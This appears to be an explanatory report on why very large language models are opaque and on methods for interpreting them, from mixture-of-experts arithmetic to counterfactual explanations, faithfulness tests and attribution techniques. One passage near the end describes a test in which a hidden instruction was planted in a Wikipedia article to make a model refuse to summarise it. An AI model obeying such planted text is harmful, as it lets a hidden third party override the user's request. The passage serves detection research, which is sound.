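# Interpretability and explainability of models with trillions of parameters

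## Why is a model with trillions of parameters called a black box?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it computes which piece of text is likely to come next, adds that piece and runs again. A chatbot produces its whole answer this way. The program's computations depend on its parameters, which are numbers set by an automatic process called training, not by engineers. The largest models of known size have between one and three trillion parameters.

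Engineers call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but do not understand how it gets from one to the other. The term is slightly misleading for language models because it suggests that their contents are hidden. Anyone with enough disk space can download several of the largest models and look at every number inside. But they still cannot tell from these numbers why a model gave a particular answer, because they lack a description of the numbers that a person could follow.

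### How a model produces one token

Kimi K3 is a convenient example because the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released it in July 2026, has published its dimensions. The model card *Kimi K3*, a data sheet published with the model, lists a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads and writes. Software cuts the incoming text into tokens and replaces each one with a list of 7,168 numbers. After that, the model works only with such lists.

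The lists pass through 93 layers, one after another. Each layer does arithmetic in two stages. In the attention stage, each token's list takes in information from the lists of earlier tokens, so "bank" after "river" gets different numbers from "bank" after "savings". The feed-forward stage then works on each token's list separately, using computing units called neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a parameter, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total.

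The result is the neuron's activation. The term also covers any other number the model computes internally while processing an input. The model computes new activations for every token, but its parameters stay the same from one question to the next.

K3's neurons are a little more elaborate. Each forms two weighted sums, $g$ and $u$, and *GC-MoE K3* (2026), an engineering paper about running the model on graphics chips, gives the curve that combines them. With the constants gathered in front, it amounts to:

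$$\text{activation} = 100 \times \sigma(g) \times \tanh\frac{g}{4} \times \tanh\frac{u}{25}$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ maps it to the range from −1 to 1. The sum $g$ works as a gate. With $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, the activation is about 4.9. With $g = -6$ and the same $u$, it is about −0.03, so the neuron adds almost nothing to the result. A neuron does only this calculation, which anyone can check with a pocket calculator.

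After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. K3 produces about 160,000 logits at each step. A standard formula converts them into probabilities by raising the constant $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 9, 6 and 5, their probabilities would be 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 percent. The program picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds.

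Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that developers start with random parameter values and have the model predict the next word in a huge stock of text, trillions of times over. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more likely. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compares the developers to someone who has watered and weeded a tomato plant but has no idea how the plant works. Developers have a design for the model's layers, but nobody assigned a job to any single parameter, so there is no record of what each one is for, as there is for the parts of an aircraft.

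### Mixture of experts

Like nearly all models of this size, K3 is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the model's parameters for each token. Using all 2.8 trillion would take a great deal of computation. In 92 of K3's 93 layers, the feed-forward stage consists of 896 small networks called experts, plus two shared ones that process every token. A small component called the router computes a score for each of the 896, adds a correction specific to each expert, and picks the top 16. Those 16 process the token, and the layer blends their outputs in proportion to the router's scores.

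K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, or 3.7 percent, are active for any single token. According to the dimensions in *GC-MoE K3*, each expert has three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 parameters, about 33 million in all. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts hold 2.7 trillion parameters, about 97 percent of the model. Almost all of the experts are idle for any given token, so only about 5 million of the roughly 250 million neurons produce an activation.

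"Expert" is a generous word for these networks, because nobody assigns one to law and another to French. Training sets the router's parameters along with all the others. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), also describes a balancing rule, unrelated to subject matter, that allocates tokens to experts according to how the router's scores are spread. Sixteen experts out of 896 can form about 7 × 10³³ different sets, in each layer, for each token. Someone who wants to know which parameters produced an answer has to check the selection for every token in it.

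### Secrecy, and which sizes are public

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, still the usual reference on the subject, separates three sources of opacity. A company may keep its system secret, most people may lack the training to read a system that is public, or the system may be so complex in operation that even specialists with full access cannot follow it. Disclosure removes secrecy, and education or hiring experts makes up for a lack of technical knowledge, but none of these makes a complex system easier for specialists to follow.

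The most capable models are black boxes to outsiders partly because their developers keep details secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let customers send text to their flagship models and receive text back, but they do not release the parameters (also called weights) or say how many there are. OpenAI published parameter counts of 117 million for GPT-1 in 2018 and 175 billion for GPT-3 in 2020, but stopped with GPT-4 in 2023.

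Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models score such disclosures each year. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they contacted 23 companies, scored 13, and asked the companies to report on their own practices. Six of the 13 (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) earned no points for basic model information, which includes model size, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Anthropic is not among the six, but it doesn't publish parameter counts for its current Claude models either.

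The firm parameter counts come from developers who release their weights publicly, most of them Chinese. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* is the model card for K3's predecessor, and DeepSeek (2026) and Alibaba's Qwen team have published similar cards. Mistral, a French company, has become more open since the Stanford index. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports both the total and active parameter counts.

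| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | Moonshot AI |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5.2% | Stanciuc |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | DeepSeek |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% | Qwen |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Moonshot AI |

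Other models of this size include Meituan's LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with just over one trillion. Google had already described GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model with nearly 1.2 trillion parameters, in 2021.

Any parameter count given for the leading closed models is an outsider's estimate. It is reasonable to guess that they have trillions of parameters, but this is not a published fact. Their size cannot be inferred from performance alone. *Kimi K3* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot, reports that the company's model trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Those two models may be larger, but better data and better training also raise test scores.

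### What remains when every number is public

Moonshot removed most of the secrecy around K3 by releasing its weights. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary external drive and amounts to about four and a half bits per parameter. Each parameter is very simple. Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format, so a parameter can take at most sixteen values before it is scaled by a factor it shares with its neighbours.

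A person reading one parameter a second, day and night, would need about 31,700 years to read a trillion of them, and nearly 89,000 years to read all of K3's.

Someone who had read every parameter would have a complete and correct record of the model, enough in principle to work out any of its answers by hand (at one multiplication a second, a single token would take around 3,300 years). But that reader still could not look up why the model recommended one medicine over another, because the parameters have no labels. Each parameter sets how strongly one number inside the model feeds into another. Whether that matters for a given answer depends on the activation it multiplies, whether the neuron's gate is open, and whether the router picked the expert that contains the parameter.

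Researchers with the weights can log every activation while the model answers. Quanta Magazine compares having both the weights and the activations to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on each neuron, but adds that all these numbers "don't add up to an explanation". Researchers can't even use them to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt without running it.

Researchers can also change a parameter or an activation and see how the output changes, a kind of control that no neuroscientist has over a brain. These experiments have taught the field a good deal, but they have also shown that simple accounts of what each part does are hard to trust. Even where researchers have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, they can sometimes alter the model's knowledge of it by editing somewhere else. Some models contain many separate clusters of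 components that all do the same thing. In other cases, when researchers switched a component off, others changed their behaviour and took over its function. A component may therefore have contributed to an answer even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged.

This kind of complexity does not require trillions of parameters, though size may add to it. Burrell's example was a small network that recognises handwritten digits. She could display the parameters feeding each neuron as a picture, but the pictures did not show the strokes and loops that people use to tell digits apart. The network sorted digits well enough, but its method did not have to match any human description of the task, because training rewards correct outputs whether or not anyone can follow how the network produces them.

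Engineers and safety researchers mostly want to understand the internal steps by which the model turns text into more text. A patient, a rejected loan applicant or a judge has less use for that and tends to want somebody to account for a particular decision, with reasons that a person can examine and, if necessary, dispute.

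## How does interpreting a mechanism differ from explaining a decision?

From here on, interpretability means understanding a model's internal mechanisms, and explainability means being able to give a person the reasons for a particular output. Either is possible without the other, as a loan model small enough to work through by hand can illustrate.

### Rival definitions

Many researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) do so in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, though they acknowledge that finer distinctions exist. Miller (2017) also uses the terms interchangeably in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists have learned about how people explain things to each other. Miller defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision,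 which is close to what explainability means in this report.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post-hoc explanation covers any useful information that people extract from a finished model, and it may leave the mechanism as obscure as before. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) instead distinguishes interpretable models from black boxes that need a separate explanation. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted enough that it provides its own explanations, which match what it computes. Rudin uses "explainable" machine learning to mean building a second model to imitate a black box and presenting the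 imitation as an explanation, and opposes this when the stakes are high.

The US standards agency, NIST, uses the two terms nearly the other way round. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, ties explainability to the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability to the meaning of the system's output in the context of its purpose. Explainability covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers why. By this definition, a vendor who published a full account of a model's internal workings would make it largely explainable, but a rejected customer might still not know the reason for the decision. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

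ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from two international standards bodies, notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. It uses explainability as the umbrella term, meaning a property that lets "a given human audience" understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. Specifying an audience is useful because reasons that satisfy an auditor may not help an applicant.

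*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, from local explainability, which deals with the model's outputs for particular tasks. This distinction is the closest to the one used here.

### A loan model with nothing hidden

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and approves any score of 5 or more:

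$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income band} - 3 \times \text{missed payments} + \text{years employed}$$

An applicant in income band 4, with two missed payments and one year in the job, scores 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, and the lender refuses the loan.

This model meets the strictest kind of transparency that Lipton describes, simulatability, which means that a person can work through every step from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. This takes a few seconds for this model, but would take thousands of years for one token of Kimi K3. But the applicant wants to know why the lender said no, and the formula supports several answers.

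| Change to the application | Income band | Missed payments | Years employed | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Refused |
| One missed payment fewer | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Approved |
| One income band more | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Approved |
| Two more years in the job | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Approved |
| A new job, one income band more | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Refused |

"You missed too many payments", "your income is too low" and "you have not been in your job long enough" are all true explanations, and the formula does not determine which one the lender should give. With three inputs, the lender could print the formula, but a trained credit model may use many more. Miller argues that showing a chain of causes is not yet an explanation, because a layperson usually can't pick out the part that answers their question.

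According to the research in Miller's survey, people explain things to each other by selecting one or two causes, and the question guides the selection. People mostly ask why one thing happened instead of another that they expected. Suppose the applicant's neighbour has the same income band and the same year of employment but no missed payments. The neighbour scores 9 and gets a loan. If the applicant asks "why them and not me?", missed payments are the only possible answer, since the two applications agree on everything else. Or suppose the applicant got a loan last year, with one missed payment and a job just started, on a score of exactly 5. If the applicant asks what has changed since then, the lender should point to the second missed payment, which lowered the score by more than the extra year of employment raised it.

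Any of the three reasons could answer a bare "why did you refuse me?" One common way to choose is to look for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. That requires a common scale for money and time, and Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that two lenders with different data may scale them differently. The lenders could then give different but correct advice about identical decisions. One might treat $5,000 of annual income as equivalent to a year on the job, and the other $10,000. If an applicant needs either $8,000 more income or one more year of employment, the income gap is worth 1.6 years on the first lender's scale, so waiting is the smaller change. On the second lender's scale it is worth 0.8 years, so earning more is the smaller change.

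US credit rules instead require lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Barocas and colleagues quote two methods from the official guidance. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants. The refused applicant above has 8 points for income, −6 for missed payments and 1 for employment. If people who just pass average 6, −3 and 2, the largest shortfall is in missed payments. If all applicants average 6, −5 and 6, because many of them have held their jobs for years, the largest shortfall is in employment. So the two methods can produce different principal reasons from the same formula and the same application.

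Even a well-chosen reason can mislead somebody who acts on it. The table's last row shows an applicant who is told that their income is too low, finds a better-paid job and loses their year of employment. They score 4, and the lender refuses them again. The explanation was true only if everything else stayed the same, and the applicant may not have known that employment counted.

Barocas and colleagues also worry about the power lenders gain by choosing what to explain. A list of easy changes may hide the fact that the decision depended mainly on something the applicant cannot change, such as race. Because loans are offered at different interest rates, not just approved or denied, the lender must also choose which rate to explain, and it can choose the one that earns it the most money. Understanding the model's mechanism is not enough to decide what the applicant should be told.

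### A correct explanation from outside

In the opposite case, a person cannot see the formula but can submit applications. They resubmit the refused application with one missed payment instead of two, and the lender's system approves it. They can now state correctly that the applicant would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, without knowing anything about how the system works.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation names some variables and their values, and states what the output would have been if those values had been different and all the others the same. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. This can help someone understand the decision, find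 grounds to contest it, or work out what to change before applying again. Several counterfactuals can be true of one decision, so Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people a varied set.

A counterfactual statement describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, but it doesn't show that the dependence is sensible. Wachter and colleagues mention somebody who trusts a person more because that person is a Capricorn. "If they had been a Leo, I would have trusted them less" would describe that judgement accurately, even though a star sign is a poor reason to trust someone.

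The explanation also applies to very few cases. Another applicant, in income band 2 with three missed payments and two years in a job, scores −3. With one fewer missed payment, the score would be 0, which is still a refusal, so the first applicant's explanation would be false for the second. Trained models can be harder to explain this way than the loan formula. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that favours people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more. An applicant told to stay longer in a job could stay too long and lose that advantage.

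Lipton notes that people routinely explain their decisions without knowing what their neurons were doing. How a person decides may be separate from how they explain the decision. Human explanations are useful, but they don't show how the brain reached a decision, which is a reason to be careful about accepting explanations from machines on the same terms.

### Local or global, post-hoc or inherent

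A local explanation concerns one output, or inputs very close to the one that produced it. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. "One missed payment fewer would have been enough" is local, while "each missed payment costs three points" is global. When a model is too complicated for a global description, researchers often approximate it near a single input with something simpler. Atakishiyev and colleagues write the task as a minimisation:

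$$\min_{g}\; L(f, g; N_x) + \lambda\, \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is the simpler function that serves as the explanation, and $N_x$ is a set of inputs near the input $x$. $L$ measures how far $g$ departs from $f$ on those inputs, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. A person still has to decide what to leave out of the lender's explanation, partly by setting $\lambda$ and partly by choosing the neighbourhood $N_x$.

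Explanations can also be either post-hoc or built into the model. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for a model that was not designed to supply it. An inherently interpretable model includes specified explanations in its own computation. In the loan formula, for example, the terms 8, −6 and 1 explain the score and add up to it.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting the label "inherently interpretable" on trust. Researchers once treated attention scores, which set how much each token takes in from the others, as an explanation built into language models, but later experiments cast doubt on whether the scores reflected the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg want built-in explanations to face the same tests as post-hoc ones. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use the label for a model that the company Guide Labs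 built to explain its outputs in certain specified ways, but they do not claim that a person could understand the whole model. By the definitions used here, an inherently interpretable model may still contain a good deal of uninterpreted mechanism.

### Plausible or faithful

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computed. It can easily be one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who is given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how the model reached it. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on the explanation, whereas a judge given a prediction with no explanation would at least know what was missing.

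Rudin gives a real example from the same field: COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simpler model to approximate it, found that race mattered in the approximation, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an approximation that uses race could match COMPAS's predictions closely even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. Outsiders cannot look up which inputs COMPAS uses because it is proprietary. In Rudin's view, ProPublica was wrong to treat a close match to COMPAS's outputs as evidence of which inputs it used.

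Asking people to rate explanations does not help here. If they could tell whether an explanation was faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg observe, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people perform a task is no better as a test of faithfulness. They describe an imaginary system that highlights "important" words in a text. When the model's answer is right, the system highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve. Every highlight would still be false as an account of the model's reasoning. (The example does assume a system that knows when the model is wrong, but any weaker link between convincing explanations and correct answers would have some of the same effect.)

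Researchers disagree about whether plausibility is worth pursuing. Miller allows that persuasion may sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause, for instance when the aim is to win a user's trust. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation, not as a property of the explanation, and regards its pursuit in AI as an ethical issue. The second position is compelling for decisions that people may want to contest. Lipton mentions college admissions, where critics have found that officials' talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Because those reasons were plausible, a rejected student who believed them would have seen no grounds for appeal.

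### Two tests of faithfulness

"Matches what the model actually computed" is still too vague to check. Madsen and colleagues turn it into two conditions. The first is agreement: the explanation has to predict what happens when somebody changes something. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change in a logit that the explanation predicts and $\Delta$ is the change that researchers observe when they run the altered model or input, agreement requires

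$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

where $\xi$ is an error that the researchers have decided to tolerate. In the loan model, the explanation "each missed payment costs three points" predicts that removing one will raise the score by 3. The score goes from 3 to 6, so the error is zero. Now suppose an analyst notices that nearly everyone the lender refuses is a tenant, and explains the refusal by saying that the applicant rents. This may fit past decisions very well. But changing "tenant" to "owner" on the application leaves the score at 3, because housing is not in the formula, and the explanation fails.

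The second condition, validity, requires that the model was trained to handle the change. Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a trained model, and a tester deletes the applicant's income to find out how much it mattered. If every application in the training data included an income, training never prepared the model for a blank. A sharp drop in the score may then show how the model reacts to a strange input and reveal little about how income affected the original decision. Testers of language models face the same problem when they replace a word with zeros or a random token. Madsen and colleagues avoid it by hiding tokens throughout training, so that a missing token becomes a familiar input.

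An explanation needs to meet both conditions, because a correct prediction is worth little if the experiment is meaningless. The validity condition favours the way Guide Labs builds its models, but it doesn't rule out explanations of other models. For example, changing "£30,000" to "£45,000" in a prompt produces ordinary text of a kind common in any large language model's training data. Madsen and colleagues set further conditions for explanations that are built into a model, such as accurate human-readable labels on its parts.

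The tolerance $\xi$ makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg had asked. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will differ from the model somewhere, and they call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". They prefer to evaluate how faithful a method is for a given task or range of inputs. How much error is acceptable depends on the case. An explanation of loan scores that is off by one point does no harm to an applicant who is ten points short, but it could mislead one who is a single point short.

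Passing also depends on what the tester changes. Suppose a second lender has no formula, only an enormous table listing every possible application with the same score the first lender would give it. Any explanation in terms of missed payments or income that passes the agreement test for one lender will pass it for the other, although one system does arithmetic and the other looks up an entry. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests of faithfulness assume that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, and these two lenders are a counterexample. The difference may not matter to an applicant. An engineer who wants to know the mechanism has to change something inside the system, such as the multiplier on missed payments or a single table entry, and see which scores change.

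## Can a decision be explained by the inputs and training data behind it?

Changing an input can produce an explanation as well as test one. Attribution methods use such changes to divide the credit for an output among what went into it, such as the words of the prompt or the examples in the training data.

### Removing words

The simplest experiment is to delete one word from a prompt and run the model again. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Usable XAI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, define the word's credit as the resulting fall in the model's confidence:

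$$a_n = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x}_n)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\tilde{x}_n$ is the prompt without its $n$th word, and $\hat{y}$ is the original answer. If deleting "salaried" lowers the probability of "approve" from 0.9 to 0.3, that word gets a credit of 0.6. For longer answers, the tester feeds the original answer back in instead of having the model write a new one, then multiplies the probabilities the model gives to each token in that answer. The product shows how likely the same text would have been without the word.

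Deleting words one at a time gives misleading results when several of them supply the same information. Suppose a contract states its end date in two places. Deleting either sentence leaves the model's answer unchanged, so the method assigns no influence to either, although the answer came from them.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, instead makes many copies of the prompt, deletes a random group of words from each, and records the model's score for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those scores, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. Each word still present adds a fixed amount to the sum, and these fitted amounts are the explanation. This is Atakishiyev and colleagues' minimisation, with the weighted sum as the simpler function $g$. Some copies of the contract lack both mentions of the end date, so both sentences now receive credit.

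### Gradients

Someone who has the model's parameters can use gradients instead of deletions. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the output would change if each number changed slightly. One backward pass, which works through the layers in reverse, computes the gradients for all the tokens. To get a single score per token, researchers either take the overall size of its gradients or multiply each number by its gradient and add up the results.

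Gradients can mislead because they describe only very small changes. Suppose an output is $\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the curve from 0 to 1 in Kimi K3's neurons, and $x$ is 10. Setting $x$ to 0 would cut the output from 0.99995 to 0.5, but the slope at 10 is only about 0.00005, which makes $x$ seem not to matter.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with this. Their method starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, moves to the actual input in small steps, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

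$$\text{credit}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, moving from 0 to 10 gives $x$ a credit of 0.49995, equal to the change in the output. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass. For text, the path is also rather odd, because a list of numbers halfway between a blank and "good" doesn't stand for any word.

In a mixture of experts, the gradient describes only the experts that the router picked, even though a slightly larger change might have made the router pick others.

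### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley worked out in the early 1950s how to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee applied the idea to machine learning in 2017 as SHAP, which treats the words of an input as players who join a team one by one. Each word gets credit for how much the model's score changes when it joins, averaged over every possible order.

Suppose a model scores the sentiment of a review that contains the phrase "not good". The score is 0 with both words removed, −1 with only "not" present, +3 with only "good", and −2 with both.

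| Order of joining | Credit to "not" | Credit to "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| "good", then "not" | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| Average | −3 | +1 | −2 |

The Shapley values are −3 for "not" and +1 for "good". For $n$ inputs, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give the general formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}} \big[\nu(T \cup \{i\}) - \nu(T)\big]$$

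Here $N$ is the full set of inputs, $T$ runs over every group that leaves out input $i$, and $\nu(T)$ is the model's score when only the inputs in $T$ are present. The fraction weights each group by the share of all orderings of the inputs in which the members of $T$ come before $i$ and the rest come after.

The credits add up to the model's score, but they leave out the most important fact about "not good", which is how the two words interact. If the words acted separately, their scores of −1 and +3 would add up to +2. The actual score is −2, so the combination contributes −4. Shapley's method splits that −4 equally between the words, which gives "not" −3 and "good" +1, and reports only these totals. Deleting "good" from "not good" raises the score from −2 to −1, but a reader who saw its credit of +1 would conclude that it had pushed the score up.

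The same problem occurs in real models. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", though neither is a positive word. The praise comes from the double negative, and masking "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative.

### What the experiments cost

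Computing an exact Shapley value requires the model's score for every combination of inputs, and $n$ inputs have $2^n$ combinations. Twenty words have about a million combinations, and a thousand tokens (a page or two of text) have about $10^{301}$, too many for any computer to evaluate. SHAP software therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

| Method | Runs for 20 inputs | Runs for 1,000 inputs |
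|---|---|---|
| Delete one input at a time | 20, plus the original | 1,000, plus the original |
| LIME | As many copies as the analyst chooses | As many copies as the analyst chooses |
| Gradient of one output score | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 50 forward, 50 backward |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | About 10³⁰¹ |

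None of these counts depends on the size of the model. The computation needed for each run does, but it depends mainly on the number of active parameters. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it reads. K3, with 104 billion active parameters, needs about 208 billion operations per token. Llama-3-70B, an older model from Meta that uses all of its 70 billion parameters for each token, needs about 140 billion. K3 has forty times as many parameters in total but needs only about one and a half times as much computation per run, though the machines running it must have enough memory to hold the whole model.

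A long prompt is a bigger obstacle to these methods than a trillion parameters. A longer prompt has more inputs to test, and each test requires more computation. If a method deletes tokens one at a time, doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the work.

### Cheaper methods

Crediting larger pieces of text can save work. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) divides the documents in a prompt into sentences. It deletes random sets of sentences, giving each sentence an even chance of staying, and measures the probability of the original answer each time. Like LIME, it then fits a weighted sum, but it uses LASSO, a technique that pushes most of the weights to zero. Because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sentences, this method needs fewer experiments than there are sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

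The method was tested mainly on models of up to 8 billion parameters, with a smaller trial on Llama-3-70B. In that trial, the method used 32 runs per answer and outperformed the alternatives tested, including attention scores and gradients. The credits were judged by whether they predicted the effect of further deletions, which is the agreement test for explanations applied to a language model.

ContextCite looks for the text that caused a statement, which may not be text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, an ordinary citation tool may find no source, because nothing in the document supports the claim. ContextCite should point to the misread sentence. In a test of detecting hidden instructions, a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, contained one meant to make a model refuse to summarise it. ContextCite instead attributed the refusal to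 a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire, which counted as a miss. But the model refused to discuss the article even without the hidden instruction, so the explanation was probably right.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduced the computation further with a method called AT2. A model's attention stage has many parallel units called heads, each with its own scores for how much to take from every earlier token. Averaging those scores over all the heads gives good credits for some models and poor ones for others, so AT2 uses deletion experiments to learn how much to rely on each head. This takes about 64,000 runs, once per model. After that, crediting a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run, because the model already computed its attention scores while writing the answer. The credits were about as accurate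 as those from fresh deletions, but the largest model tested was Llama-3.1-8B.

ContextCite and AT2 both give each piece of text a single number, so they would miss the −4 in "not good". SPEX aims to recover such interactions without trying every combination. It assumes that only a few groups of inputs matter, and it chooses which inputs to delete in each run with an error-correcting code, the kind used to reconstruct messages from noisy signals. Each important group leaves a recognisable pattern across the results. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, where earlier interaction methods stopped at around 20.

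Kang and colleagues ran their main tests on a model of 3 billion parameters and a much smaller one. They also tried SPEX on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, whose size is not public, using a variant of the trolley problem. In the original, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. In the variant, the trolley is heading away from them, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still answered wrongly 92.1 percent of the time, rejecting the statement that you should not pull it. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley", which explains little. SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original problem, which is plausible, but the interaction alone doesn't prove it.

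SPEX still needs many runs of the model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, estimate about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. On K3, with a prompt of 1,000 tokens, explaining one answer would take over an hour on a chip that does a thousand trillion operations a second. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. To use this pattern, ProxySPEX trains a set of decision trees to imitate the model's scores on masked text, then reads the interactions off the trees. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, it was as accurate as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs.

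An imitation can be wrong, as Rudin's objection to the analysis of COMPAS showed. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that if the trees match the model poorly, the interactions may not reflect the model's reasoning. ProxySHAP, a method by Thies and colleagues, measures where the trees and the model disagree and uses the difference to correct the result. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. But the correction becomes unreliable for large groups of inputs, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for problems with fewer than 30 inputs.

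### Passing the credit backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs the model's parameters. It starts with a logit and passes it back through the layers, dividing the credit at each neuron in proportion to what each source contributed. Suppose a neuron added 4 from one source and 2 from another, and the method has assigned that neuron a credit of 3. The first source then gets 2 and the second gets 1. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the underlying principle as conservation, which means that the credits in every layer should add up to the original logit.

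Attention makes this harder because it multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, and there is no obvious way to divide credit for the product between them. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) worked out rules for doing so in *AttnLRP*. Their method takes about as much computation as one backward pass and assigns credit to the numbers inside the model as well as the input tokens. They tested it on Mixtral 8x7b, a mixture of experts with about 47 billion parameters, so this design, which the largest models share, is not in itself a barrier.

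The choice of rules is still disputed. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions for language models ignored how a model encodes each token's position, so some credit was lost and the totals no longer matched.

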